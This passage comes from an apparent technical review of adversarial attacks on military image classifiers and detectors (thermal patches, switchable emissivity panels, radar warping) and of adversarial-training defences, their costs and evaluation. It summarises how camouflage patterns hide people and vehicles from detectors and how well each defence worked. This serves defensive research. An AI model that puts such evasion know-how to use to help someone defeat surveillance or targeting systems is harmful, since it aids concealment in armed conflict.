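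Thermal cameras also have few pixels, so fine detail disappears with distance. Wei, Wang and colleagues used a camera with 160 by 120 pixels. Their attack succeeded more than 90% of the time at one and two metres but only about 34% of the time at the longest distance, which was no more than four metres. Yong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection*, found the opposite with a single large shape. It hid a person in 31% of cases at 15 to 25 metres and in all cases at 35 to 45 metres, because up close the camera picked up more of the detail a detector needs to recognise a person despite the shape.

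### Few adjustable values, but many patterns

These limits make the attacks simpler to describe. Wei, Wang and colleagues calculate that their blocks have about 4,000 times fewer adjustable values than a textured patch of 300 by 300 pixels. The shapes that Yong and colleagues used are nearly as simple, since 13 complex numbers, or 26 real ones, define the whole outline.

Yong and colleagues tested whether training on simple shapes would protect a detector from attack. They further trained one copy of the detector YOLOv3 on people covered by rectangles, triangles, ellipses, stars and similar shapes, and another copy on outlines that the attack had optimised. They then designed new patches against each retrained detector. Training on simple shapes did not stop the attack, but training on optimised outlines made the detector more resistant.

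Two other studies got better results by training on random patterns. *Adversarial Infrared Blocks* added randomly placed blocks to the training images, and *Adversarial Infrared Curves* (2023) added random curves. Both then attacked the retrained detector with optimised patterns of the same kind, and the attacks succeeded far less often than before retraining.

The results are compatible because the random examples in those two studies were much closer to the attack. Randomly placed blocks hid 44.6% of people from the undefended detector, and optimised placement hid only 49.2%, so a detector that learned to cope with random blocks had learned to cope with most of the attack. With the car stickers of Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, random shapes hid the car in 18% of simulated views and designed ones in 96%. Most random stickers would be easy training examples, and a detector could handle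 all of them without becoming much more resistant to the designed ones.

Engineers can train on random patterns if those do nearly as much damage as designed ones. Otherwise, they have to run the attack itself during training, as the min-max method requires, and know roughly what kind of attack to run. The small number of adjustable values isn't enough to determine which case applies.

### Results of the defence tests

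*Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations* (Wei, Yu and Huang, 2023) reports the smallest improvement. The table compares its result with those of three other studies, all of which attacked YOLOv3 detectors trained to find pedestrians. An attack succeeds if the detector no longer reports a person it found before the attack. Figures are in per cent.

| Study | Success before training | Success after training | Attack run afresh on the trained detector? | Clean average precision, before and after |
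|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei, Yu and Huang | 93.6 | 64.6 | Not stated | After: not reported |
| *Adversarial Infrared Blocks* | 49.2 | 14.9 | Yes | 90.7, 95.4 |
| *Adversarial Infrared Curves* | 94.8 | 39.6 | Yes | 90.7, 90.9 |
| *Thermal Topology Collapse*, old patch | 86.2 | 28.2 | No | After: not reported |
| *Thermal Topology Collapse*, new patch | 86.2 | 36.9 | Yes | After: not reported |

Wei, Wang and colleagues measured average precision instead, using the newer detector YOLOv5. They generated new attacked images throughout training, then attacked the finished detector again. Average precision under attack rose from 43.0% to 91.6%, and on clean images it was 94.9%, compared with 94.8% before adversarial training. This is the best result of the group, but the attack was one of the weaker ones, since it had removed only 40% of the undefended detector's detections.

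The 64.6% is hard to interpret because Wei, Yu and Huang do not describe their training examples. For their training method, they cite the paper that introduced the fast gradient sign method. If they trained on that method's faint changes and tested on patches, one would expect a modest gain, since radar networks trained on PGD gained nothing against reflectors. If they trained on patches, the result is more worrying, because nearly two-thirds of the attacks still worked.

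The low figure for blocks is partly due to the limit on the attacker's search. The black-box attack tries different block positions and uses only the detector's outputs. It made an average of 473 tries per image before adversarial training and 902 after. The search was limited to ten rounds of 100 candidates, or about 1,000 tries, so most of the failed attacks had probably run out of tries. An opponent with a captured detector could search for much longer or use its gradients.

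Adversarial training did better than every other defence in these comparisons. Wei, Yu and Huang found that blurring the image left attack success at 85.6% and adding random noise left it at 78.8%. Blurring had removed most of the effect of PGD on radar images, but it has little to remove from a heat pattern, which is already smooth. *Adversarial Infrared Curves* and *Thermal Topology Collapse* also tested painting over the pattern. Both gave the software the pattern's exact location, which a real system would have to find first, yet attack success was still 48.3% in the first study and 66.1% in the second.

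Changing the type of detector sometimes helped as much as adversarial training did. DETR, which uses attention to relate all parts of an image, had nearly the same clean precision as the other detectors in these studies. Hu, Guo and colleagues' attack hid 20% of people from DETR and 90% from Faster R-CNN in road scenes collected by the camera company FLIR, even though they designed a separate pattern for each detector. The attack hid 62% of people from DETR in a separate collection of night scenes. Adversarial training also seems to suit some designs better than others. Yong and colleagues found clear gains for YOLOv3 and RetinaNet but little for Faster R-CNN, which they attributed to its more complex structure.

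All of these defence tests were digital. The researchers drew the patterns on existing thermal images for both training and testing, so the detectors were never trained or tested on a real pad or film, whose edges blur and whose temperature drifts. The evidence is also narrower than the number of papers suggests, because Chengyin Hu led the studies of blocks, curves and the universal patch.

### A patch redesigned against the trained detector

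Many infrared attacks compute a new pattern for each image, but a person walking past a camera could not keep changing the pattern they wear. Hu, Guo and colleagues designed one universal patch meant to hide everyone in a collection of images. When people wore such a patch in front of a real camera, it hid them from an undefended detector in 92.6% of images.

They then retrained YOLOv3 on five attacked images for every clean one. The success rate of the patch designed for the original detector fell from 86.2% to 28.2%. A new patch, designed by the same process against the retrained detector, succeeded 36.9% of the time.

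The 36.9% figure is the better measure of the defence because it comes from an adaptive attack. An army that fields a new detector has to expect its opponent to obtain a copy, or at least observe what it misses, and design a new patch. The 28.2% figure measures only how well old patches would keep working until then.

Even the higher figure probably understates what a determined opponent could do. The design process compared 50 candidates over ten rounds without using the detector's gradients. On the FLIR images, it reached 62.4% against an undefended detector, only seven points above the 55.4% reached by the best of a set of random patterns, so it probably did not find the most effective pattern against the trained detector either.

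The choice of images matters about as much as the defence. Hu, Guo and colleagues tested the defence on one of their five image collections, MFNet, where the attack on YOLOv3 was strongest. On M3FD, which has more varied weather, a patch designed for that collection hid only 35.7% of people from an undefended detector.

The paper doesn't report how well the retrained detector finds people without a patch, which is a serious gap because its detection rate for people wearing one depends on this too. With an attack success rate of 36.9%, a detector that finds 90% of people without a patch would find 57% of those wearing the new one. If training has reduced the 90% to 70%, it would find only 44%.

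Such a loss is plausible with so few clean images in the mix. The detector could also learn to treat a cold patch as a sign of a person, the risk that Bayer and colleagues described for printed patches. *Adversarial Infrared Curves* used the same ratio without losing precision on clean images, which is some reassurance. But it used random curves and a different collection of images, and it did not test whether cold shapes on empty ground cause false alarms.

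Lowering the reporting threshold can help here too, as it could with the patched cars on the street. In the outdoor trial by Yong and colleagues, a patch hid a person at 35 to 45 metres in every case when the threshold was 0.50, but in only 10% of cases when it was 0.10. How many false alarms a lower threshold adds depends on the detector. In digital tests, the attack reduced YOLOv3's average precision only from 100% to 91%, so patched people still mostly scored higher than the background. It reduced Faster R-CNN's to 21%, so a lower threshold would help that detector much less.

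### Why accuracy on clean images sometimes rose

None of the infrared studies that measured clean accuracy after training found a loss, whereas visible-light detectors trained against faint changes to every pixel lost more than 20 points. The kind of attack probably explains most of the difference. A cold block hides only part of a person, so the detector can still use fine detail elsewhere. Training on partly hidden objects is a common way to improve detectors even when nobody expects an attack. Visible-light detectors trained on patches also lost little clean accuracy.

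Extra data and additional training may help explain the rise from 90.7% to 95.4% in *Adversarial Infrared Blocks*. The original detector had only 710 training images, so the versions with blocks may have served as useful extra data. The retrained detector also had more training in total. The study lacks a fair comparison, which would give the original detector the same amount of extra training on clean images.

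A 2020 study of networks for infrared surveillance, partly funded by the US Air Force Research Laboratory, reported larger gains using PGD instead of patches. A ResNet classifier's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 83.1% on clean images and from 12.2% to 69.1% on attacked ones. The accuracy of a small eight-layer network rose from 49% to 60% on clean images and from 11% to 46% on attacked ones. Taken at face value, these results would mean that adversarial training does not reduce accuracy on clean infrared images.

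However, the training images were CIFAR-10 photographs that the researchers had turned grey, blurred slightly and adjusted for contrast, not infrared images. A grey photograph of a lorry records reflected light rather than heat from the engine, so these results are weak evidence of how the models would perform on thermal images. The same gains appeared in colour, where a ResNet trained on the original photographs improved from about 92% to 94.6% accuracy on clean images and reached 85.7% under attack. Three years later, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation budget was still about 71%, so the attack in the 2020 study must have been much easier to resist.

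Accuracy before retraining was also low. A network that gets 49% on CIFAR-10 has plenty of room to improve with any further training, and the retraining data included every clean image plus an attacked copy of each. The gains therefore combine the effects of more training, more data and the attacks themselves.

The study did include real thermal images of ships. On these, the retrained ResNet improved by 6 points on clean images and 58 under attack. This is better evidence, but ships are one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so if every test image showed a ship, a network could score higher just by labelling more images "ship".

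### Surfaces that change during use

The patterns described so far are fixed once made. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues, most of them at China's National University of Defense Technology, described a panel of 24 cells whose emissivity can be switched electrically. The cells change how much heat they radiate without changing temperature, so the pattern doesn't blur as a heated one would. The emissivity changes by 0.32, and the apparent temperatures of the light and dark cells differed by 2 to 3 °C. By the rule given earlier, these figures correspond to a surface 6 to 9 °C warmer than its surroundings.

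Chen and colleagues designed one pattern for open country and another for city streets, and tested both on people in front of each background. The table gives attack success in per cent. The fixed patterns were made of ordinary materials, and the last two rows give results for the switchable panel.

| Pattern | Open country | City |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, general | 82.4 | 52.8 |
| Fixed, designed for open country | 91.2 | 31.0 |
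| Fixed, designed for the city | 68.6 | 80.4 |
| Switchable, set for open country | 82.4 | 41.7 |
| Switchable, set for the city | 68.6 | 56.3 |

Switching to the right pattern gained about 14 points in either setting. But the panel did worse than the matching fixed pattern, especially in the city, where its 56.3% was hardly better than the general pattern's 52.8%. The abstract of *AdvDyn* reports success of up to 91.55% from switching, while the panel reached 82.4% at most. For now, the panel's advantage is that one object can work fairly well in both settings.

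A detector trained on a single fixed pattern would have trouble with such a panel, because the opponent could switch to a pattern absent from the training images. After losing some vehicles, the opponent could send out new settings without repainting anything. The defender would have to collect examples, retrain and install a new model. The main paper reports no test against an adversarially trained detector, so it is not yet known how much protection would be lost.

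Training on the whole family of patterns might protect the detector better. If each cell is either on or off, 24 cells allow about 16.8 million patterns, too many to train on one by one, but an attack algorithm could quickly search for the most harmful one at each training step. The results also suggest training against several backgrounds, since the same pattern can be nearly twice as effective in one place as in another. Testing a defence in the city with only the open-country setting would overstate how well it works.

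Switching could also reveal the wearer, because a surface whose apparent temperature jumps between video frames is unusual, and software that compares frames might detect it. The published tests measure success frame by frame and don't cover this possibility.

### From pedestrians to vehicles

Pedestrians are convenient to study because public thermal data sets show many of them and their temperature varies little. Vehicles are harder for both sides because their thermal appearance changes so much. Zhu and colleagues note that a real car's heat is also much more uneven, with the engine far hotter than the rest. The opponent has to design a pattern that works whether the vehicle is hot, cold or half warmed by the sun, but has a large, rigid surface to put it on.

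Attacks on vehicles can succeed. Zhu and colleagues used stickers to hide real cars from Faster R-CNN in 91.5% of views, taken from many angles and distances, compared with 6.2% for stickers of random shape and 0.7% for no stickers. Wei, Yu and Huang hid a vehicle from a detector for aerial images in 696 of 750 video frames. *Adversarial Infrared Curves* reported a lower average success rate of 42.5% across six vehicle detectors, but its attack was developed for people and averaged 76.8% across six pedestrian detectors.

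The last two studies tested defences only on pedestrians. The thermal footage of military vehicles that Van Lier and colleagues attacked would be more suitable for testing a defence. Applying the pedestrian results to tanks is risky, because the largest reductions came from training on random patterns, and random stickers on a real car hardly ever fooled the detector. Training for vehicles would probably have to use designed patterns, computed on thermal models of each vehicle with its engine running and with its engine cold.

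## Tests against attacks that were not in the training

Researchers use "overfitting" for two failures of adversarial training. In robust overfitting, a model resists an attack on its training images but resists the same attack less well on new images. In attack-specific overfitting, a model resists the attack types used in training, even on new images, but fails against other types. Stopping training earlier or adding training images reduces robust overfitting, but neither measure does much against the worst unfamiliar attacks, which a wartime opponent has good reason to look for.

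### Training for too long

Engineers usually train an ordinary network for as long as they can, because accuracy on new images seldom falls. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that longer adversarial training can reduce robust accuracy on new images. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tracked robust accuracy throughout. After 100 passes through the training images, the parameter updates became smaller, as planned. Robust accuracy on test images soon peaked at 56.8%, then fell to 48.6% by the end, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising.

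The same thing happened on every set of photographs tested. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Images | Budget | Best during training | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 |

The remedy is early stopping, which keeps the version of the network from before the decline. To find that version without looking at the test images, Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 of the 50,000 training images and measured robust accuracy on them. The version they picked had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test images, against 53.3% for the best version.

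Early stopping also accounted for much of the apparent progress. The published robust accuracy of TRADES, 56.6%, came from a version saved partway through training, and TRADES scored only 49.4% when Rice and colleagues trained it to the end. Plain adversarial training, stopped early, reached 57.7% on the same test. Small differences between defences on MSTAR are suspect for the same reason, including the gap of less than two points between TRADES and plain adversarial training in the tests by Xu and colleagues.

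Other standard remedies for overfitting, such as penalising large parameters or blanking out parts of the training images, did no better than early stopping. Only early stopping combined with 500,000 extra unlabelled photographs did clearly better, at 59.8%. Later work added more remedies. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) lists data augmentation and "flatness" penalties, which favour parameters that can change slightly without raising the loss, and notes that the problem is worse at 8/255 than at 2/255. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes attempts to find the attacked examples that drive the decline and to change how the network trains on them. But *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still calls robust overfitting a central failure and says that early stopping and averaging the parameters over time only partly relieve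 it.

Early stopping is harder with a small radar set. The same 2% share of MSTAR's training images would be about 73 images. A robust accuracy near 75% measured on 73 images is uncertain by about five points either way, which is a large part of the eight-point fall that early stopping is meant to detect. Setting aside more images leaves fewer for training. The set-aside images also need to show other vehicles in other places, or the chosen network may be the one that most closely fits the grass in the training images.

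### Training on one attack and meeting another

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a test for the second failure and enlarged it in 2023. Its core is eight attacks that change ImageNet photographs in ways that look nothing like faint noise. For example, one adds snow, one overlays rings like wood grain, one covers the picture with coloured polygons and one warps it. Each attack has adjustable settings, such as the brightness of every snowflake, and PGD searches for the settings that do the most harm. The attacker has full knowledge of the model, and the defender may not train on any of the eight attacks.

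The table gives accuracy in per cent. ResNet-50 is a mid-sized network, and ConvNeXt-V2-large is a bigger, newer one trained on many more photographs.

| Network and training | Clean | Small change to every pixel (4/255) | Average over the eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50, trained with a per-pixel limit (8/255) | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 |
| ResNet-50, trained with a limit on the overall change | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 |
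| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 |

Adversarial training gave only weak protection against attacks that were not in the training. ResNet-50 lost more than 20 points of accuracy on clean images and gained an average of about 8 to 12 points against unfamiliar attacks. The average overstates the protection against some attacks. The version trained with a per-pixel limit correctly classified 23.9% of images under the wood-grain attack but only 0.7% under the polygon attack.

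The last row shows a problem with measuring robustness by PGD alone. The large network had no adversarial training and PGD fooled it every time, yet it did better against the eight attacks than either defended ResNet-50. Adversarial training can still help large networks. For what appears to be the same mid-sized ConvNeXt design, it raised the average from 9.7% to 22.3% but lowered clean accuracy from 83.8% to 76.1%.

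Training with a larger budget for one attack can also make a network less robust to others. An earlier version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* scored each network relative to networks trained on the attack being tested. When the training budget rose from 8/255 to 16/255, the score against the training attack, per-pixel changes, rose from 82.6 to 89.1, but the average over six other attacks fell from 42.2 to 37.5. An engineer who tested only with the training attack would have chosen the larger budget.

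In the most direct recent follow-up, *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) trained a CIFAR-10 network against an attack that makes changes of limited overall size. The network classified 69.7% of images correctly under that attack, but only 2.1% under one that warps the image by shifting pixels slightly.

Adversarial training can fail even against attacks similar to those used in training. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) tested five detectors of AI-faked images. After the detectors were trained on the one-step fast gradient sign method, that attack succeeded at most 1.4% of the time, but PGD, its several-step counterpart, succeeded between 8% and 72% of the time. The detectors had apparently learned to recognise the traces of one algorithm. The object detector with adjustable filters failed in much the same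 way when Li, Chen and Hu shortened PGD's steps.

### Warping a radar image

Training on PGD had given radar networks no protection against computed reflectors. In *SRAW-Attack*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) tried an attack that moves the image's content instead of adding to it. They divided an MSTAR image into a three-by-three grid and used the centre of each cell as a control point. The attack uses gradients to find the most harmful shifts of these nine points, and the image stretches smoothly between them. It allows the point on the vehicle to move only slightly but lets the eight points on the background move further.

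On average across eight undefended networks, warping succeeded on 78.6% of the images the networks had classified correctly, compared with 73.0% for PGD. The table gives success rates in per cent for one of these networks, a ResNet, with and without two defences.

| Attack | No defence | Trained on PGD | JPEG compression of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 64.51 | 45.73 | 61.38 |
| PGD | 79.13 | 48.33 | 46.24 |
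| Warping | 81.73 | 62.95 | 78.60 |

Training on PGD lowered the success rate of PGD attacks by 31 percentage points and that of warping attacks by 19. Some robustness therefore carried over, but warping still fooled the defended network on most images. Compressing the images hardly changed warping's success rate, presumably because compression removes fine noise and a smooth warp contains none.

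These figures are rough. On three of the eight undefended networks, PGD succeeded less often than the one-step attack, though it should do at least as well within the same budget. It was probably badly tuned, and a better-tuned PGD might have come closer to warping. Zhang, Qin and colleagues do not give the defended network's clean accuracy or specify whether they recomputed the attacks against it. They also split MSTAR at random, so many test images have nearly identical images in the training set.

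The paper's argument about the background matters more than its exact numbers. The paper uses the term "negative robustness" for a network that seems robust because it relies on the clutter around the vehicle. An attack that disturbs only the tank leaves the grass intact, so the network still classifies the image as a tank and the test counts as a success for the defence. Warping the background is meant to expose this dependence.

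The argument is plausible because other studies had already shown that MSTAR networks use the grass, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Zhang, Qin and colleagues support the argument with heat maps showing a network's attention on the background. Loosening the limits on the vehicle and on the background generally raised the success rate, but this doesn't show how much each contributed. A clearer test would attack the vehicle and the background separately, then compare a defended network's accuracy in each case.

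Zhang, Qin and colleagues concede that warping remains difficult to carry out physically, and suggest that deceptive jamming might one day achieve it. For now, warping matters more as a test than as a threat, because bright points on a vehicle also shift when its turret turns. A network that small displacements can fool may therefore have trouble without any attack.

### A defence that failed on hyperspectral images

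A hyperspectral camera records each point on the ground in up to hundreds of narrow wavelength bands, which helps to tell materials apart. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image*, used four public scenes to test a variant of adversarial training designed for remote sensing. The variant trains the network first on clean images, then on clean and attacked images together, adding the two losses to encourage consistent answers. The table compares its accuracy, in per cent, with that of plain adversarial training on the same network, a ResNet-18, under a 50-step PGD attack.

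| Scene | Plain, clean | Plain, PGD | Variant, clean | Variant, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavia | 97.09 | 75.33 | 86.82 | 28.83 |
| Salinas | 87.19 | 86.40 | 99.64 | 62.90 |
| Houston | 92.50 | 34.20 | 95.84 | 6.16 |
| Washington | 88.14 | 77.92 | 94.25 | 40.04 |

The variant improved clean accuracy in Salinas, Houston and Washington, but its accuracy under attack fell by 23 to 47 points in all four scenes. An army that compared only clean accuracy would have picked it in those three.

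Zhang, Jiang and colleagues attribute the loss to overconfidence that the network acquires on clean images. That may be right, but the explanation could be partly simpler, since giving clean images a share of the training objective leaves less weight on resisting attacks. Much of the loss came from the first stage. In Pavia, adding only that stage cut accuracy under PGD from 75% to 37%. In Houston, it also cut clean accuracy from 93% to 41%, which is odd for a stage that trains on clean images and suggests that training was unstable. The study doesn't report how much results varied between repeated runs.

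It also found that errors after plain adversarial training were concentrated in one class. In the Pavia University scene, many misclassified points were labelled "meadows", and a disproportionate number of these were bare soil. Two sets of ordinary satellite photographs did not show this pattern. If vehicle classifiers behaved like the hyperspectral ones, a model could have respectable average accuracy and still label a rare missile launcher as a common truck nearly every time.

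### How a weak test makes a defence look strong

Testing robust accuracy with a weak attack can make a vulnerable network look well defended. In the Houston scene, the network with ordinary training classified 84% of images correctly under Carlini and Wagner's attack, but only 34% under PGD and 28% under AutoAttack, a standard set of several attacks.

Misleading gradients are a common cause of such errors. Suppose an engineer modifies the three-pixel classifier from the start of the report to round every pixel to the nearest 0.01 before computing its score. A tiny change to a pixel now usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and PGD never changes the image. The test would show perfect robustness. But the attacked image from before, with pixels at 0.45, 0.25 and 0.75, is unchanged by the rounding and still scores −0.10, which means "truck". The attacker can find it by computing gradients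 as if the rounding were absent. Rice and colleagues note that many published defences relied on obscured gradients like these, and that stronger attacks later defeated them.

Too few steps can have the same effect. In the toy case, the image still scored 0.02 after one step of 0.03 and changed class only at the second, so a one-step test would have counted it as safe. The early version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* trained most of its networks on 10-step attacks and tested them with 200 steps, then repeated the tests with 50 steps and got nearly the same results. This is good evidence that the attacks had run long enough.

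A test can also fail because its attacks were designed against a different model. Xu and colleagues had built their attacks against an undefended radar network. Infrared patches regained part of their effect once researchers redesigned them against the retrained detector. Even when attacks are built on a substitute model, the choice of substitute matters. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) trained 36 models and found that attacks built on adversarially trained models transfer better than attacks built on ordinary ones. An opponent who cannot obtain the defended model can therefore adversarially train a substitute, and a defender should test against attacks built on such substitutes.

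Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defences, made AutoAttack the standard test because researchers' own evaluations so often overestimated robustness. They also invite adaptive attacks, since designers could otherwise tune a defence to AutoAttack. For a target-recognition model, a credible report would give:

- clean accuracy before and after adversarial training, on vehicles and ground absent from the training images;
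- what the attacker knows, with every attack recomputed against the complete system, including any filters;
- accuracy at several budgets, rising until the attack nearly always succeeds, because a model that survives unlimited changes points to a broken attack;
- the number of steps and random restarts, with evidence that more of them change little;
- results for an attack that uses no gradients and for a transfer attack built on an adversarially trained model;
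- results for attack types left out of training, listed one by one;
- accuracy for each class, the spread between training runs, and how the engineers decided when to stop training.

None of the radar, aerial or infrared studies described so far reports all of this.

### Training on many attacks at once

If a model resists mainly the attacks it has trained on, an obvious remedy is to train it on more kinds. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with four kinds of attack: changes of limited overall size, small changes to every pixel, warping and recolouring. The last column counts an image as correct only if the network withstands all four. All figures except hours are percentages.

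| Training | Hours | Clean | Average over four | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited overall change only | 8.7 | 91.2 | 36.3 | 1.2 |
| One of the four at random for each batch | 13.2 | 86.3 | 54.3 | 30.8 |
| All four on every image, averaged | 51.6 | 87.8 | 54.5 | 30.4 |
| The most harmful of the four for each image | 61.1 | 84.3 | 54.2 | 37.4 |
| Attacks added one after another, with a penalty | 26.9 | 87.6 | 58.9 | 34.9 |

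At first, an opponent with a choice of four attacks could fool the network almost every time. After training on several kinds of attack, the network withstood all four on about a third of images. Training on the most harmful attack for each image took seven times as long as training on one kind and lowered accuracy on clean images by seven points. Picking a kind at random for each batch brought most of the benefit with one and a half times the computing, so an army with a limited budget might start there.

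The last row resembles what an army would do in practice, updating a fielded model whenever a new attack appears. Each update can weaken the model's defenses against earlier attacks. After further training on warping alone, the network's accuracy rose from 2% to 55% under warping but fell from 70% to 45% under the original attack. After the next update, on small changes to every pixel, accuracy under warping dropped back to 11%. Tramèr and Boneh's theory allows for such conflicts between kinds of change, but much of the loss here is probably simple forgetting of earlier training.

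Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues reduced the forgetting by keeping some of the old attacks in each update and adding a penalty that grows when an attack moves the network's raw scores far from their values on the clean image. In the first stage, the penalty raised accuracy under warping, which the network had not yet trained on, from 2% to 48%. The 48% figure is uncertain because another of their tests, with half the penalty, gave 17%, and because they ran the warping attack for only 20 steps. On two other sets of photographs, training on all the attacks from the start worked better than adding them one at a time.

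Training a model to resist more known attacks doesn't ensure that it will resist unknown ones much better. In the early version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, training on two kinds of faint change took twice as much computing as training on one, and raised the score against the other attacks from 50.7 to 50.9. The later version reports a rise from 21.4% to 51.1% on CIFAR-10 for a method that trains on three kinds. But elsewhere it lists 45.8% for a network of the same design trained on one kind, so the true gain may be closer to five points.

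Kaufmann and colleagues did about as well with less computation by combining adversarial training with PixMix, which blends training photographs with abstract patterns. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy against unfamiliar attacks from 37.3% to 45.1% and clean accuracy from 89.3% to 91.4%. Weather effects had similarly helped the car detector on the side street.

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) made the broadest comparison, in *MultiRobustBench*. They tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each, and no network had trained on all of them. They compared each network's accuracy with that of a network trained on exactly the attack being tested. On average, the best defence reached 68% of that network's accuracy. Against their worst attacks, the best defence reached 3%, and every network did worse than random guessing. Attacks that move pixels around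 were generally the hardest to resist.

Judging a defence by the worst of 180 attacks is strict, but an opponent with a captured model could try them all and use the most effective one. Adding a million generated training images raised the average score across the attacks and left the worst-case score about the same. Longer training also raised the average but lowered the worst-case score, so an engineer who tracked only the average would have kept training.

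*MultiRobustBench* notes that there are infinitely many ways to change an image without changing what a person sees in it, so no list of attacks can be complete. A military opponent has even more freedom, since a camouflage pattern can be obvious to people if only software analyzes the images. The opponent also chooses an attack after engineers have fixed the training list. Adding an attack to that list requires software that can simulate it realistically during training, which is easy for faint noise and much harder for wet netting or a cage of scrap metal.

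Training on many attacks still makes sense for known and easy methods, which an opponent would otherwise use first. To estimate accuracy against an unfamiliar attack, engineers can leave one kind of attack out of training, test the model on it, and repeat this for each kind. The lowest result is a better guide to how the model will perform when it first encounters a new attack than its accuracy on attacks used in training, but it may still be too high, because the defender thought of every attack in the test.

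## Measured costs in computing, hardware and everyday accuracy

Ten-step adversarial training takes roughly eight to eleven times as much computing as ordinary training. A small radar classifier takes a couple of hours to train this way on one graphics card, and faster methods can cut that time by more than half. A large detector that has to resist many kinds of attack can take months. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images for as long as the model is in use. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how often the opponent attacks and how much the training helps against the attacks the opponent chooses.

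### The computing bill

An ordinary training update takes one forward pass, in which the network computes its answer, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. PGD with $K$ steps adds $K$ more pairs of passes to build the attacked image, so each update takes about $K+1$ times as many passes, or eleven times as many with ten steps.

This count slightly overstates the computation, because some passes involve less arithmetic than others. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a backward pass for updating parameters takes about as much computation as two forward passes, while one that only finds the gradient for the pixels takes about as much as one. An ordinary update is therefore equivalent to 1 + 2 = 3 forward passes. Each attack step is equivalent to 1 + 1 = 2, so plain ten-step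 training comes to 10 × 2 + 3 = 23, or 7.7 times an ordinary update. For TRADES, which also runs the clean image through the network, Bartoldson and colleagues calculate 27, or nine times an ordinary update.

Even if adversarial training takes nine times as much computing as ordinary training, the total is still small for a small dataset. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD, making 100 passes through the images, in 116 minutes of graphics-card time. MSTAR has about a fourteenth as many training images, but a radar image of 128 by 128 pixels has 16 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image. If time grows in proportion to the number of pixels, the same training on MSTAR would take about two and a quarter hours, short enough for a laboratory to repeat every night.

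If ordinary training of a large detector takes three days, adversarial training that takes nine times as long would need 27. Training on the most harmful of four attacks, which multiplied the time by seven on CIFAR-10, would bring it to about 190 days. Leaving out each kind of attack in turn for testing adds four more long runs. Some runs may also fail, as adversarial fine-tuning did with few street images, and new enemy paint can require retraining from the start. Using more processors shortens the training time but does not reduce the total computing cost.

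### Free and single-step training

Two methods avoid most of the extra passes. "Free" adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses each backward pass to compute gradients for both the parameters and the pixels. This adds little computation and lets the program update the network and the attack together. The program repeats each batch several times so the attack can build up, and makes correspondingly fewer passes through the whole training set.

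Single-step training sets $K$ to 1 and uses the fast gradient sign method. By the same arithmetic, an update takes as much compute as 2 + 3 = 5 forward passes, or 1.7 times the ordinary amount. In 2020, Wong, Rice and Kolter made this method more reliable by starting the attack from a random point within the budget.

Pan and Yao compared more than twenty methods on the same network, with three training runs for each. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack.

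| Training | Minutes | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step, no random start | 33 | 69.2 | 37.3 |
| Single-step, random start | 32 | 77.7 | 43.1 |
| Free | 33 | 75.2 | 44.3 |
| LIET, an improved single-step method | 43 | 80.7 | 50.0 |
| PGD | 116 | 85.4 | 44.3 |
| PGD with averaged parameters | 117 | 82.4 | 50.5 |

Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or beat PGD. They say they averaged the parameters over time in every method, yet they list PGD both with and without averaging, so LIET is most fairly compared with PGD with averaging, in the last row. LIET comes within half a point of that result in 37% of the time. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, LIET reached 19.9% against PGD's 19.8%, in 40% of the time.

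Pan and Yao developed LIET themselves, but another group's method did nearly as well, with robust accuracy of 49.9% on CIFAR-10 and 19.6% on Tiny-ImageNet. That method needed 18.6 GB of memory on Tiny-ImageNet, four times as much as PGD. Free training reached only 13.5% robust accuracy on the same dataset. These methods do save time, but the simplest ones lose a good deal of robustness.

### When single-step training collapses

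Single-step training can also fail abruptly, a problem researchers call catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (2026) describes accuracy under PGD dropping to 0% within a few passes through the training images, while accuracy under the one-step attack rises sharply. Robust overfitting, by contrast, reduces robustness gradually.

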